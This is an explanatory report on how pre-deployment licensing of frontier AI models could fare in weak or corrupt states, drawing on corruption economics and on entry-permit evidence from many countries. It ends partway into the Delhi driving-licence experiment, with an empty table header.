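# Licensing advanced AI where the state is weak or corrupt

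## How a licence works and how corruption enters it

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license drivers, doctors, banks, medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors for much the same reason. Some harms are too large or too hard to repair to leave to lawsuits afterwards, so an official checks first. Legislators and researchers have recently proposed licensing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. A pre-deployment licence is one that a developer must have before releasing an AI model. It is usually meant for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The United States reviewed frontier models in 2026, China registers generative AI services, and India and Kenya have put forward permission rules of their own. A clearance that no law requires, but that developers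 cannot safely do without, is a de facto licence.

Advocates of licensing AI mostly assume that the officials who issue licences are competent and honest. In many countries these officials are overworked or badly paid, and in some they take bribes to approve applications. Economists have studied such officials for half a century, mostly in their dealings with factories and truckers and in tax collection, and most of their reasoning applies to AI with little change.

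### What an AI licence would cover

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) divides frontier model development into three stages, each of which a government could license. The developer first acquires hardware, usually thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that it owns or rents. It then trains the model, which starts as random numbers and learns from huge amounts of data. Finally, it deploys the model, either by opening it to users through a website or publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. In Smith's example of the full scheme, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A government could also grant a single licence at the start with conditions attached, or license only the release and demand evidence then about how the training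 went.

Each gate stops different harms. A licence for release alone comes too late if thieves copy a model from a poorly guarded data centre during training, which is the case that worries Smith. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) separates two kinds of release: publishing the weights, and giving access through an API, which lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers. If an approval turns out to be a mistake, a regulator can order the developer to switch off an API, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded.

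Smith considered giving the licensing decision to the American Commerce Department, which had experience with export controls on chips, to the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and knows how to keep nuclear secrets, or to a new agency. He found that none of them fitted well, and he pointed out that the federal government lacked the expertise in machine learning that companies and universities had. Mark and Scher take the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and reactors as their models, but they fear that ordinary federal procedure may be too slow for AI. A ministry with three engineers would have these problems in a worse form than the United States, which is rich and has a large civil service.

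### Two errors and three weaknesses

A licensing office can wrongly approve an unsafe model or wrongly refuse a safe one. Delay is a partial form of wrongful refusal, since it keeps a safe model off the market until the licence is issued.

Let *u* be the share of applications that are for unsafe models, *H* the harm from releasing an unsafe model and *B* the benefit of releasing a safe one. If the office passes a fraction *a* of the unsafe models and blocks a fraction *s* of the safe ones, the expected loss from its errors per application is *uaH* + (1 − *u*)*sB*. A stricter office lowers *a* but raises *s*. Better tests and better staff can lower both. Corruption can raise both, because an office may block safe models when applicants refuse to pay bribes and pass unsafe ones when they pay.

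Three conditions lie behind these errors. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its own rules, which depends on staff, skill, money and records. Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case when no published rule fixes the answer. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, with or without bribes. An honest agency can still take a year to open a file, or have no one who can understand a safety report. Another agency can employ excellent engineers who see that a model is dangerous but approve it because they hope to work for the developer. More training and faster computers would help the first agency but not the second.

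Discretion can also be a weakness. Officials need some of it because no rule foresees every case, but a corrupt official can sell it. If a published rule fixes the answer, he can no longer sell his judgment, though he can still sell speed or a false entry in the record. Such a rule requires a measurable pass mark, and Smith wrote in early 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was still in its infancy. When a test result needs interpretation, whoever interprets it has discretion, whatever the statute says.

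Understaffing and corruption also make each other harder to detect. When a file sits for three months, the delay looks the same whether the cause is that the office has only two engineers or that nobody has paid a bribe.

### Extortion and collusion

An official commits extortion by demanding payment for a permit the applicant is entitled to. In collusion, an official or auditor takes payment to pass an applicant who should fail. Both payments are called bribes, but the victims differ. An extorted developer loses money and so has a reason to complain. When the two sides collude, both gain at the public's expense, and neither has a reason to report it.

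Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, modelled collusion and extortion together and found that both weaken deterrence in the same way. A person's incentive to obey a rule is the difference between what he expects to pay if he breaks it and what he expects to pay if he keeps it. Collusion lowers the first amount, since the bribe is smaller than the fine, and extortion raises the second, since innocent people pay too. In their numerical example, the fine is $10,000 and the state catches 11% of offenders, so an honest system deters everyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence. If enforcers take bribes worth 70% of the fine and can frame innocent people 30% as often as they catch guilty ones, the threshold drops to (1 − 0.3) × 0.11 × 0.7 × $10,000, or $539. Similarly, a developer who expects to pay the licensing office whether or not its model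 is safe has less reason to spend money on making it safe.

Remedies for one form of corruption can encourage the other. Mishra and Mookherjee, in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, consider an inspector who receives a bonus, a fraction *r* of every dollar in fines he brings in. If he and a polluting firm agree to hide an offence, together they save 1 − *r* on each dollar of fine concealed. But there is a probability *q* that the story leaks to the press, in which case the firm pays a penalty of *k* and the inspector a penalty of *j* per dollar concealed. They hide the offence when 1 − *r* > *q*(*k* + *j*). If, to use invented figures, the leak probability is 5% and the penalties are two dollars each, the right side is 0.2, and the bonus has to reach 80% of the fine to stop them hiding the offence. But an inspector on 80% commission has a strong incentive to invent offences. Tax farmers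 of earlier centuries, who bought the right to collect taxes, had a similar incentive and harassed taxpayers.

The firm's right to appeal restrains an inspector who invents violations, but less so where courts are weak. Suppose an appeal costs *c*, and the court discovers the truth with probability *x* and refunds the cost to a firm that wins. In the model, the inspector can then overstate the fine by *c*(1 − *x*)/*x* before the firm finds it worthwhile to appeal. That amount equals the cost of the appeal if the court discovers the truth half the time, and nine times the cost if it does so one time in ten. An AI developer would also lose the months that the appeal takes, even if it won.

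Mishra and Mookherjee propose leaving some corruption in place and resetting the fines so that fines and bribes together deter as much as the law intended. That works for pollution, which comes in degrees. It works poorly for a licence, which is either granted or refused, because once a developer has bribed its way to approval, its unsafe model is released.

Economists disagree about whether to fight bribery or extortion harder. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the state should not punish extortion at all, because enforcers who fear the penalty will carry out their threats to frame people instead. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that the best-designed organisation may tolerate bribery but never extortion, since extortion penalises good behaviour while a bribe at least costs the wrongdoer something. Their ranking suits small offences better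 than dangerous products, because a developer that pays a large bribe to release a dangerous AI model is in a sense penalised, but the model still reaches the public. Their practical advice to make evidence hard to falsify still applies, since it gives officials less opportunity for either bribery or extortion.

### One office or several

Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, ask how the number and arrangement of offices affect bribes. They treat a permit as a good that officials sell for private gain. Control over access brings them a rent, meaning income beyond what the work itself would earn. The size of the rent depends on whether an applicant needs approval from every office or only one.

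When a firm needs several permits from separate offices and each office sets its own bribe, each official raises his price until he begins to lose customers, ignoring the customers his colleagues lose as a result. In an invented example with the three stages of AI licensing, the full set of permits is worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to different developers, spread evenly over that range. If one boss collected for all three offices, he would charge $50,000 in total, and half the developers would pay. Three independent offices each charge $25,000, so the total is $75,000 and only a quarter of the developers go ahead. The officials' combined takings also fall, from $25,000 to $18,750 per potential applicant. With ten offices, the total reaches about $91,000 and only about 9% of developers go ahead. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that weak governments, which do not control their own agencies,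 have very high levels of corruption. They add that bribery distorts an economy more than a tax of the same size would, because it has to stay secret.

The opposite happens when any of several offices can grant the same permit. An applicant asked for a bribe at one office can go to another, so officials undercut each other and the bribe for a permit the applicant is entitled to falls towards zero.

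Letting developers choose among competing offices is a good remedy for extortion, but it is dangerous where collusion is the worry, because a developer whose model should fail needs to find only one official who will pass it. Requiring every office to approve the model makes collusion harder, since a dishonest developer must corrupt all of them, but it also exposes an honest developer to a separate demand for money from each. No arrangement of offices is best for both problems, so anyone who designs a licence has to know which is more common in the country.

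### Capture and the three-tier model

The bribe-taker in these models acts for himself, but capture can bias a whole agency. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is normally "acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits the firms it covers. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", which readers have since attached to the article.

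Stigler asked why an industry with political power would seek regulation rather than cash. He answered that new firms would crowd in to share a subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps them out. He cited the American board that regulated airlines, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and the federal insurer of bank deposits, which had used its powers to cut the entry of new banks by 60%. He also noted that truckers filed more than 5,000 applications for new certificates a year while the number of licensed carriers kept falling. ProMarket (2021) explains in a retrospective on Stigler's article that industries win such favours because a compact group of producers can organise more easily than a scattered public of consumers.

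Stigler stated his thesis too strongly. Another anniversary essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of its weaknesses, and Stigler's own evidence is more mixed than the thesis suggests. Under the American oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, so political power did not simply follow size. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a rule can do real good for health or safety and still favour large, established firms, because they bear the cost of compliance more easily. Smith gave the same warning about AI, where a heavy licence could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies. Large developers may therefore welcome a licence for both good and bad reasons.

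Stigler explained why firms want to influence a regulator in their favour. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) explained how they do it, using a hierarchy with three tiers, from top to bottom: a principal who cannot observe the work, a supervisor who can observe it and reports to the principal, and an agent who does it. For AI, these would be the government, the licensing office and the developer. The supervisor may also be a third-party auditor, a private body that checks a firm and reports to the regulator.

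Tirole's example is a factory engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. The owner sees only that the worker has delivered. If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, he gives the engineer a fixed wage, the engineer has no reason to lie, and the owner pays the worker according to the report. If the owner cannot see every payment, the worker has a reason to bribe the engineer whenever an honest report would cost him money, and the two can always split what a false report saves. In the extreme case, where the owner has no other sign of quality, he learns nothing from the engineer's reports and would do better not to employ an engineer. Licensing comes close to this case when the government cannot test a model itself and no accident has yet revealed whether the model was safe.

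Firms seldom pay regulators in cash. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, thought later jobs with the regulated firm were more common, as were friendships, campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency, and industry restraint in criticising the agency's failings. In their model, the agency sometimes finds proof that a firm's costs are low, which would let Congress pay the firm less. The agency cannot forge this proof, but it can hide it and claim to have found nothing. To prevent this, Congress has to offer the agency a reward for disclosure so large that the firm would lose money by matching it. The more the firm stands to gain from silence, the more this reward costs the public. Congress therefore does best to change the rules to leave the firm with less at stake.

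Tirole drew two more remedies from his model. Organisations can keep the relationship between supervisor and supervised short, because favours take time to repay, and they can govern by impersonal rules that leave the supervisor no discretion. But in a small country where few people understand AI, rotating supervisors may leave the post to someone who doesn't, and rigid rules make officials apply a rule even when they agree it makes no sense in a particular case.

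### When a corrupt deal pays

The terms of a corrupt deal fit in one line of algebra. Let *G* be what the applicant gains from an approval it should not get, *p* the chance that someone detects the deal, *L* the official's loss if caught and *F* the applicant's. The official accepts any bribe above *pL*, his expected loss. The applicant will pay up to *G* − *pF*, its gain less its own expected loss. A bribe that suits both exists when *pL* is less than *G* − *pF*, which rearranges to

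*G* > *p*(*L* + *F*).

In an invented case, a developer would earn $50 million from releasing a model that should fail its review. The chance of detection is 5%. If caught, the official would lose his post and pension, worth $120,000 to him, and the developer would pay a $10 million fine. Their combined expected penalty is 0.05 × $10,120,000, or $506,000, about a hundredth of the gain. The official would accept any bribe above his expected loss of $6,000, and the developer could pay up to $49.5 million. If they split the surplus evenly, the bribe would be about $24.8 million. Even if the official got only 1% of the surplus, he would receive about $500,000, four times the value of his post and pension.

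The table changes one element of the case at a time.

| Change to the example | Gain *G* | Expected penalty *p*(*L* + *F*) | Does a deal exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $506,000 | Yes |
| Fine ten times larger ($100 million) | $50 million | $5.0 million | Yes |
| Detection ten times likelier (50%) | $50 million | $5.1 million | Yes |
| Certain detection | $50 million | $10.1 million | Yes |
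| Fine of $1 billion | $50 million | $50.0 million | No, by a hair |
| Smaller stake | $400,000 | $506,000 | No |

Even certain detection would not stop the deal, because the developer keeps its $50 million and pays the fine out of it. If detection also cancels the approval before the developer has earned anything, the condition becomes (1 − *p*)*G* > *p*(*L* + *F*), and a detection rate of about 83% would stop the deal. Most inspectorates detect far less than that, and cancellation has little effect once the weights are public. One way to raise *p* is the back-check, in which someone independent repeats a sample of the tests to catch false reports.

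At a detection rate of 5%, only a fine close to $1 billion is enough, and it deters only if the developer can pay it and a court will enforce it. Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine at the offender's wealth for this reason. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) found that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution, because corruptible inspectors look for violations partly in the hope of bribes. In the working paper behind their article, Polinsky and Shavell argued that even a penalty too small to stop a deal deters some violations, because it adds to the total the offender pays. In the example, it adds half a million dollars to the price of a $50 million approval, which will deter very few.

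The same arithmetic makes it expensive to pay officials to be honest. Suppose the developer must spend two dollars to give an official one dollar's worth of favours, because the favours have to be disguised. Under Laffont and Tirole's condition, the government would then have to offer that official $25 million for an honest report.

All of this concerns illegal bribes. Bardhan (1997), in a survey of the economics of corruption, notes that favours can be corrupt without being illegal, and gives the example of regulators who take jobs in the industry after they retire. For such a favour, *L* and *F* are both zero, so the right side of the condition is zero and any gain makes the deal worthwhile, however good detection is. The state can outlaw the favour, or it can give the official less to decide and the developer less to gain from the decision.

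## Business entry permits: the 85-country study and later reforms

Almost every government requires some paperwork before a person can open a business, so economists can compare entry permits across countries. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) compared the rules in 85 countries as they stood in 1999. It examined whether permits protect the public or enrich the officials who issue them, and concluded that they mostly benefit officials. The World Bank later used the same method to produce an annual ranking, and governments competed to improve their positions. Several countries also reduced their permit requirements, some of them one town at a time, and those reforms are better evidence of cause and effect than the original comparison.

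### What the study counted

Rules differ by industry, region and size of firm, so Djankov and colleagues imagined the same firm in every country. It was a domestically owned limited company with 5 to 50 employees that rented premises in the largest city and did general commercial or industrial work. They assumed it was exempt from industry-specific rules, including environmental ones.

For this firm, the researchers recorded the number of procedures, the time and the cost. A procedure was any legally required step that brought the founder into contact with someone outside the firm, such as a ministry, a notary or a bank. A Bulgarian founder who collected her certificate at the company registry and then paid the fee at a bank had completed two procedures. The time was the official number of business days, assuming that the founder knew every step in advance and took steps in parallel where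 she could. The cost covered fees, forms, stamps and notaries, but not bribes. The figures came from government documents, which the researchers checked with the agencies and with at least one local law firm in each country.

The average country required 10.5 procedures, which took 47 business days and cost 47% of a year's income per head. Canada required 2 procedures and the Dominican Republic 21. The official time ranged from 2 days in Australia and Canada to 152 in Madagascar. Rich countries generally required less, as the averages for each quarter of the sample show.

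| Countries by income per head | Procedures | Of which safety, health or environment | Official business days | Official cost as a share of annual income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest quarter | 6.8 | 0.05 | 24.5 | 10% |
| Second quarter | 11.1 | 0.38 | 49.3 | 33% |
| Third quarter | 12.3 | 0.66 | 53.1 | 41% |
| Poorest quarter | 11.9 | 0.86 | 63.8 | 108% |

There were many exceptions. Zimbabwe and Mongolia required only 5 procedures, while Italy required 16 and France 15. A French founder had to produce proof of a clean criminal record and an extract of his marriage status from the city hall, publish a notice in an approved journal, register four copies of the company's articles with the tax office, and notify the post office of the new firm. In New Zealand, a founder cleared the company's name on a website and then registered online with two authorities, which took three days.

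The official figures did not always match what founders did. In Georgia the law required 13 procedures, 69 business days and $375 in fees, but an advisory firm would complete the whole process in three days for $610. Djankov and colleagues used the official figures because they wanted to study the rules as written.

### Protection or tollbooth

The 85-country study tested two theories of why governments require permits to start a business. In the public interest theory, which the study traces to the economist Arthur Pigou, governments screen new firms to keep out swindlers, polluters and makers of shoddy goods. If that is right, countries with more procedures should have better products and less pollution. The rival theory, public choice, has two versions. In Stigler's version, established firms obtain the rules to keep out competitors. In the tollbooth version, politicians and officials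 create permits so that they can charge for them. If the tollbooth version is right, countries with more procedures should have more corruption, without better products or less pollution.

The study used regressions to estimate how much an outcome differs between countries with more and fewer procedures but the same income per head. The equations use the logarithm of the number of procedures, so multiplying a coefficient by 0.69 gives the difference associated with twice as many procedures. The table shows the published coefficients converted this way.

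| Outcome | Difference that goes with twice as many procedures, at the same income | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption score (1 is most corrupt, 10 least) | 1.3 points worse | Yes |
| Unofficial economy | Larger by 4.5% of GDP | Yes |
| Unofficial employment in the capital | Higher by 9.6 percentage points | Yes |
| ISO 9000 quality certificates per 1,000 people | 0.11 fewer | Yes |
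| Water pollution per worker | Almost none | No |
| Deaths from accidental poisoning | 5% more | No |
| Deaths from intestinal infections | About twice as many | Yes |
| Perceived competition (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.1 points lower | No |

None of the rows supports the public interest theory. The corruption result is large. The researchers calculate that ten fewer procedures are associated with an improvement in the corruption score about equal to the gap between Italy and France. They also checked that the scores were not simply measuring complaints about red tape.

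Djankov and colleagues also asked which governments regulate entry most heavily. On five of six measures of political accountability, more accountable governments required fewer procedures, again at equal incomes. One measure scores how tightly other institutions limit the chief executive, from one to seven, and its coefficient implies that a country at the top of the scale has about half as many procedures as a country at the bottom. This counts against a defense of permits that accepts corruption as a side effect of screening, and holds that countries with many cheats and bad courts need more screening even if it brings more corruption. If permits served the public, governments that answer to the public should require more of them.

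### How far the inference holds

Entry procedures don't cause intestinal infections. If countries with twice the procedures have twice the deaths from these infections, even at the same income, they must differ in some other way, such as the quality of their water supply or the general competence of their governments. That difference may also explain much of the link with corruption, and Djankov and colleagues said that they could not rule this out. When they repeated the tests while holding press freedom and the quality of the courts constant, heavier regulation was still not associated with better outcomes. This is further evidence against the public interest theory, but it doesn't show that the permits cause corruption. Corrupt officials could also be adding procedures.

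A country's legal tradition explained more of the variation than any of the political measures. Among countries with the same income, those whose commercial law comes from the French code had about twice as many procedures as those whose commercial law comes from English law. Much of the paperwork may therefore be inherited. Officials can collect bribes on an inherited form as easily as on one they invented, but if the form was inherited, the tollbooth view explains how officials use the permit better than why it exists.

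The link with corruption was also weaker in the poorer half of countries, which matter most for this report. Doubling the number of procedures was associated with a corruption score 1.3 points worse in the richer half but only 0.5 points worse in the poorer half. The official number of days had no detectable relation to corruption in the poorer half. Djankov and colleagues took this as evidence against one excuse for heavy regulation, that well-meaning poor countries copy rich countries' rules and then fail to enforce them. If that were so, they argued, the rules should do most damage in poor countries. But a simpler explanation for the missing relation with official days is that in many poor countries few firms wait the official number of days.

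### Official rules and actual deals

For its Doing Business index, which applied the method of the 85-country study every year, the World Bank asked local lawyers and accountants how long a typical firm would need to comply fully with the law. For its Enterprise Surveys, it asked managers how long their own permits had taken. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2010) compared the two sets of answers for more than 100 countries in *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators*.

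The times in the index and the times firms reported were only weakly related. According to the index, starting a business in Ecuador took 65 days. Of the 265 Ecuadorian firms that reported getting an operating licence, the fastest tenth needed a day or less and the slowest tenth 60 days or more. For construction permits, the official time in the median country was 210 days, while firms reported 59 days on average. Where the index improved over time, firms' reported times were as likely to get longer as shorter.

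The gap also varied between firms. The predicted wait for a favoured firm (at the 25th percentile) was only 2.7 days longer in a country where a construction permit officially takes 601 days than in one where it takes 77. For a disfavoured firm (at the 90th percentile), the predicted wait was 130 days longer. A stricter law thus hardly delayed firms with the right connections or the money for a fixer, and the burden fell on the rest.

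*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) draws the general conclusion that strict rules under a weak government create room for "deals" instead of working as rules. Deals are outcomes that depend on who the applicant is and what he offers. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), an earlier study of African firms, found that the gap between law and practice widened as the formal burden grew. The firms avoided the official cost of complying but paid to do so.

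Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019), in *Doing business in a deals world*, then asked how the strength of the state affects this. They used 136 surveys, each with at least 30 firms that had obtained a construction permit. They called any permit issued within 15 days a quick deal, and thought this too short a time for an office to review the project properly. About a third of firms had a quick deal. In India in 2014, the official time was about 180 days, but firms reported an average of 33. Individual answers ranged from one day to a year.

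However, speed was not a reliable sign of bad government. Quick deals made up 94% of permits in Sudan and 83% in Malaysia. Malaysian offices may be fast because they are well run, while Sudanese offices may be fast because nobody reads the files. A quick approval is as hard to interpret as a slow one, so a regulator that wants to show its reviews are real needs other evidence, such as a record of what the reviewer tested.

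The same researchers estimated how the share of quick deals changes as the law gets stricter. Let *S* be an index of state capability that runs from about zero to eight. In one of their equations, each extra official day changes the share of quick deals by roughly

0.07 − 0.03*S* percentage points.

In a capable state, with *S* at 6, a rule that is 100 days longer is associated with 11 percentage points fewer quick deals, as a legislator would hope, but in a very weak state, with *S* at 1, it is associated with about 4 points more. The association changes sign at an *S* of about 2.3. Kar and colleagues explain the reversal by comparing a demanding rule in a weak state to a heavy truck on a half-built bridge. The rule gives firms so much reason to evade it, and officials so many offers, that the office's ordinary discipline breaks down.

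The evidence for the reversal is weak. The 0.07 estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only the finding that strictness works better in stronger states is secure. The surveys also covered only firms that had received a permit, not those that gave up or never applied, so they probably make the process look quicker than it is.

In their 85-country study, Djankov and colleagues found that more procedures on paper did not bring better products or less pollution. That could be because officials used the procedures to collect bribes, or because they never carried out the checks. The two explanations call for different remedies. A government should abolish procedures that exist only to collect bribes, but abolishing sound checks that nobody performs saves firms money and leaves the public as unprotected as before.

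### Doing Business and its replacement

Critics faulted Doing Business long before its scandal. According to the Bretton Woods Project report *World Bank's Doing Business Report* (2017), the World Bank's own evaluation office said that Doing Business measured "the costs but not the benefits of regulation". In 2013 an independent panel chaired by Trevor Manuel, a former South African minister, called the composition of its measures misleading for much the same reason. A government could raise its score by dropping either a useless form or a fire inspection.

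Changes in method also affected the ranking. India's national press widely celebrated the country's rise from 130th to 100th in 2017, but Kar and colleagues cite a recalculation with a constant method that shows a much smaller rise.

In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank paused the index and hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. China had been heading for 85th place in the 2018 edition but came out 78th, according to the Daily Monitor's *Ex-World Bank bosses cited in faking Doing Business reports*. Staff had changed three of China's indicators, including starting a business, the measure that descends from the 85-country study. The investigators reported pressure from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and direct involvement by its then chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, while the Bank was seeking more capital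 from its member states. Georgieva told Devex that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings" (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*). Simeon Djankov, the first author of the 85-country study, also appears in the report. Bank researchers said they had feared retaliation from him if they objected, according to MarketBeat's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021).

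The World Bank (2021) discontinued the index on 16 September 2021. The irregularities concern editions published almost two decades after the 85-country study, so they are no reason to doubt its data from 1999. They do show that a regulatory score can become unreliable once governments care about it. Chinese officials had lobbied the Bank repeatedly, and the Bank needed China's goodwill, so the supervisor in the three-tier model depended on the party it was scoring.

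The replacement, Business Ready, tries to address the gap between law and practice by measuring both. It scores the quality of a country's regulations, the public services that support them (such as online portals and registries that exchange data), and how efficiently firms get through the process. The first edition, in 2024, covered 50 economies. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covers 101 and draws on nearly 5,000 local experts and 58,000 surveyed firms. On average, countries scored worst on public services, meaning that many governments have written decent rules without building the systems to run them. The shortfall was almost three times larger in countries with young workforces than in those with ageing ones.

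Business Ready can't yet show whether a reform worked. The Bank warns that a country's score may change between editions because of changes in method or coverage, and it has promised to cover all 164 economies only by the end of 2026. The best evidence on the effects of removing a permit still comes from individual countries.

### India's industrial licences

India's licensing system went far beyond company registration. Under the Industries (Development and Regulation) Act of 1951, a manufacturer above a certain size needed a licence from the central government to open a factory, expand one substantially, make a new product or move. Officials in Delhi judged applications against the targets of the national plan, so they decided how much cement or how many scooters the country should produce, and which firm should produce them. Indians called the system the licence raj, and critics of AI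 permission rules have recently revived the name.

The law gave officials great discretion, because no published rule could settle which of two competent firms should get the right to make scooters. It also gave large firms a way to keep others out. In an official inquiry in 1967, the economist R. K. Hazari found that big business houses, especially the Birla group, had used up the capacity the plan allowed by filing large numbers of applications early. They never used many of the licences they won. An honest official could produce this result by handling applications in the order they arrived.

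The government dismantled the system in two main steps, freeing about a third of industries from licensing in 1985 and most of the rest in 1991. In *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (2008), Aghion, Burgess and colleagues used this timing to measure the effect of ending licensing. They followed manufacturing industries in 16 Indian states from 1980 to 1997 and compared industries before and after they lost their licence requirement with industries whose status had not changed. Because the central government freed an industry everywhere at once, they could also compare the same industry in different states.

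After delicensing, industries grew faster in states whose labour law favoured employers than in states whose law favoured workers. Aghion and colleagues explain that employers in the first group could hire and dismiss freely enough to take up the new opportunities, and that investment moved towards those states. Removing the central permit therefore widened the differences between states, because the licence had hidden the effects of the other rules that firms respond to.

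The comparison is more convincing than the one across 85 countries because it follows the same industries over time under one national government. But states with pro-employer laws may have differed in other ways that helped them grow. Aghion and colleagues measured output, employment and investment. They did not study whether factories became more dangerous, and they had little reason to, since the licence had rationed production and never certified factories as safe.

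When the Indian government deregulated industry in 1991, it distinguished between permits that ration production and permits that guard against dangers such as explosions. It kept compulsory licensing for 18 groups of industries, including hazardous chemicals, explosives and defence equipment, and its reasons included security, safety and the environment.

### Fast registration in Mexico and Portugal

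Mexico's reform was narrower, covering only businesses in industries that the authorities classed as low-risk. In 2002 the federal government began helping municipalities set up fast-track offices (SARE, by their Spanish initials) to register these businesses. The average time to register with a municipality fell from about 30 days to less than two. Municipalities adopted the reform at different dates, so researchers could compare those that already had an office with those still waiting for one. They could also compare low-risk industries with others in the same town.

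Bruhn (2011), in *License to Sell*, used the national employment survey, which records whether people run a registered business. The reform raised the number of registered businesses in eligible industries by 5%. Most of the new owners had previously worked for a wage. Owners of existing unregistered businesses were no more likely to register than before, which suggests that slow paperwork was not what had kept them from registering. Competition from the new businesses cut the income of established ones by about 3%, as Stigler would have predicted.

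Kaplan, Piedra and Seira (2011), in *Entry regulation and business start-ups*, studied the same reform with social security records, which show when a firm first registers employees. They found a 5% increase in the number of new firms registered each month, most of it in the first 15 months, whereas Bruhn found a 5% increase in the total number of registered businesses. If, for illustration, new firms each year equalled a tenth of all existing firms, 5% more of them for 15 months would add only about 0.6% to the total. The two data sets cover different kinds of business, so both estimates may be right, but Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the programme had achieved much less than the World Bank and the Mexican government had claimed.

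Portugal, a richer country, went further. Before 2005, a founder there had to visit several agencies, fill in about 20 forms, pay around €2,000 and wait between 54 and 78 days. The government then opened one-stop shops where a founder could register a company in under an hour for less than €400. Founders chose a name from a pre-approved list and used standard articles of association, which removed most of the official's discretion.

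The shops opened in different counties at different times. *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?* (Branstetter, Lima and colleagues, 2014) matched the openings to records of Portuguese firms and their workers. The reform increased start-ups by about 17% and created about seven more jobs a month per 100,000 inhabitants. The extra firms were small, mostly in farming, construction or retail, and less likely to survive two years than comparable firms founded before the reform. Their owners had less schooling than other founders.

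So the old procedure had screened applicants, though by the money and patience it required. It kept out people with little money or little confidence in their plans, and some of those plans were weak. Any slow, expensive licence will select applicants this way, whatever its officials intend.

These reforms are reasonably good evidence that simpler entry rules bring in more firms, and that the gains are smaller than reformers promised. None of the studies measured bribes directly, and the evidence from Mexico and Portugal covers only start-ups, jobs and incomes. Still, an hour at a single counter plausibly leaves less room for extortion than two months among several agencies, as Shleifer and Vishny's reasoning about separate offices implies.

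### Why a safety licence is different

The record supports removing permits that check nothing much more strongly than it supports removing, or refusing to create, permits that check for danger. Of the average 10.5 procedures in the 85-country study, only about half a procedure concerned safety, health or the environment. The researchers deliberately made their imaginary firm exempt from industry-specific rules, which left out checks that a real chemical plant or pharmacy would have faced. They classed more than half of the procedures as screening, but that category included steps such as checking the company's name, publishing a notice and joining the chamber of commerce. Mexico limited its fast track to low-risk businesses, and India kept licences for explosives.

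Wrongly approving an ordinary shop does little harm, and the registry was already approving nearly every unsafe applicant. Abolishing the procedure reduces wrongful refusals and barely changes the number of wrongful approvals, so these reforms could do some good with almost no loss of safety.

An AI licence has value only if a wrongful approval could do great harm and the review stops a good share of unsafe models. Abolishing a working review would allow that harm, and a count of new start-ups would not measure it. In a weak state, however, the review may not work. The evidence on deals suggests that a strict AI statute could leave well-connected developers with approval in a few days and everyone else with a long wait. The office would then still approve unsafe models while blocking more safe ones. Finding out whether officials in such a state can be made to catch dangerous applicants requires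 evidence from permits that test for danger, which company registration never did.

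## Driving licences in Delhi

Getting a driving licence, unlike registering a company, involves a test for danger. An official watches the applicant drive and should refuse a licence to anyone who can't control a car. In 2004 and 2005 the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that deals with private business, ran an experiment to see whether the test in Delhi worked this way. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) reports that, among applicants whom the experimenters left alone, 70% of those who got a licence never took the road test and 61% could not drive.

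### The rules and the experiment

Delhi had nine transport offices, and an applicant could use only the one for his own police district. Each office therefore had a monopoly, which by Shleifer and Vishny's reasoning is the arrangement that most favours extortion. To get a learner's licence, the applicant first had to submit proof of age, proof of residence, a photograph and a medical certificate, then pass a colour-blindness test and a 20-question written exam. Between 30 and 180 days later, he could take the road test for a permanent licence. If he failed, he could try again after a week. The official fees came to 450 rupees, or about $10 at the time.

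Recruiters stood outside four of the offices and approached men who wanted their first licence to drive a car. They excluded women because every woman in a pilot study had dropped out. 822 people joined. Each received 200 rupees at the start and was promised 800 more for returning with a licence to answer a final survey.

The experimenters divided the participants at random into three groups. The comparison group only had to get a licence and come back. The bonus group could earn an extra 2,000 rupees, about a third of a typical participant's monthly pay, by getting the permanent licence within 31 days of the learner's licence, one day more than the legal minimum. The lesson group could take up to 15 free half-hour driving lessons straight away. The bonus made people keener to have a licence and the lessons made them better drivers, so the experiment could measure whether the offices responded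 to keenness or to driving skill.

When participants returned with their licences, an accredited driving school gave them a surprise driving test, without knowing which group each man was in. The tester first asked each man to tell the accelerator from the brake, point to the clutch and describe the gears. Anyone who got one wrong failed immediately, because the tester would not take him out on the road. The table uses a lenient standard, counting only these men as unable to drive.

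| | Comparison group | Bonus group | Lesson group |
|---|---|---|---|
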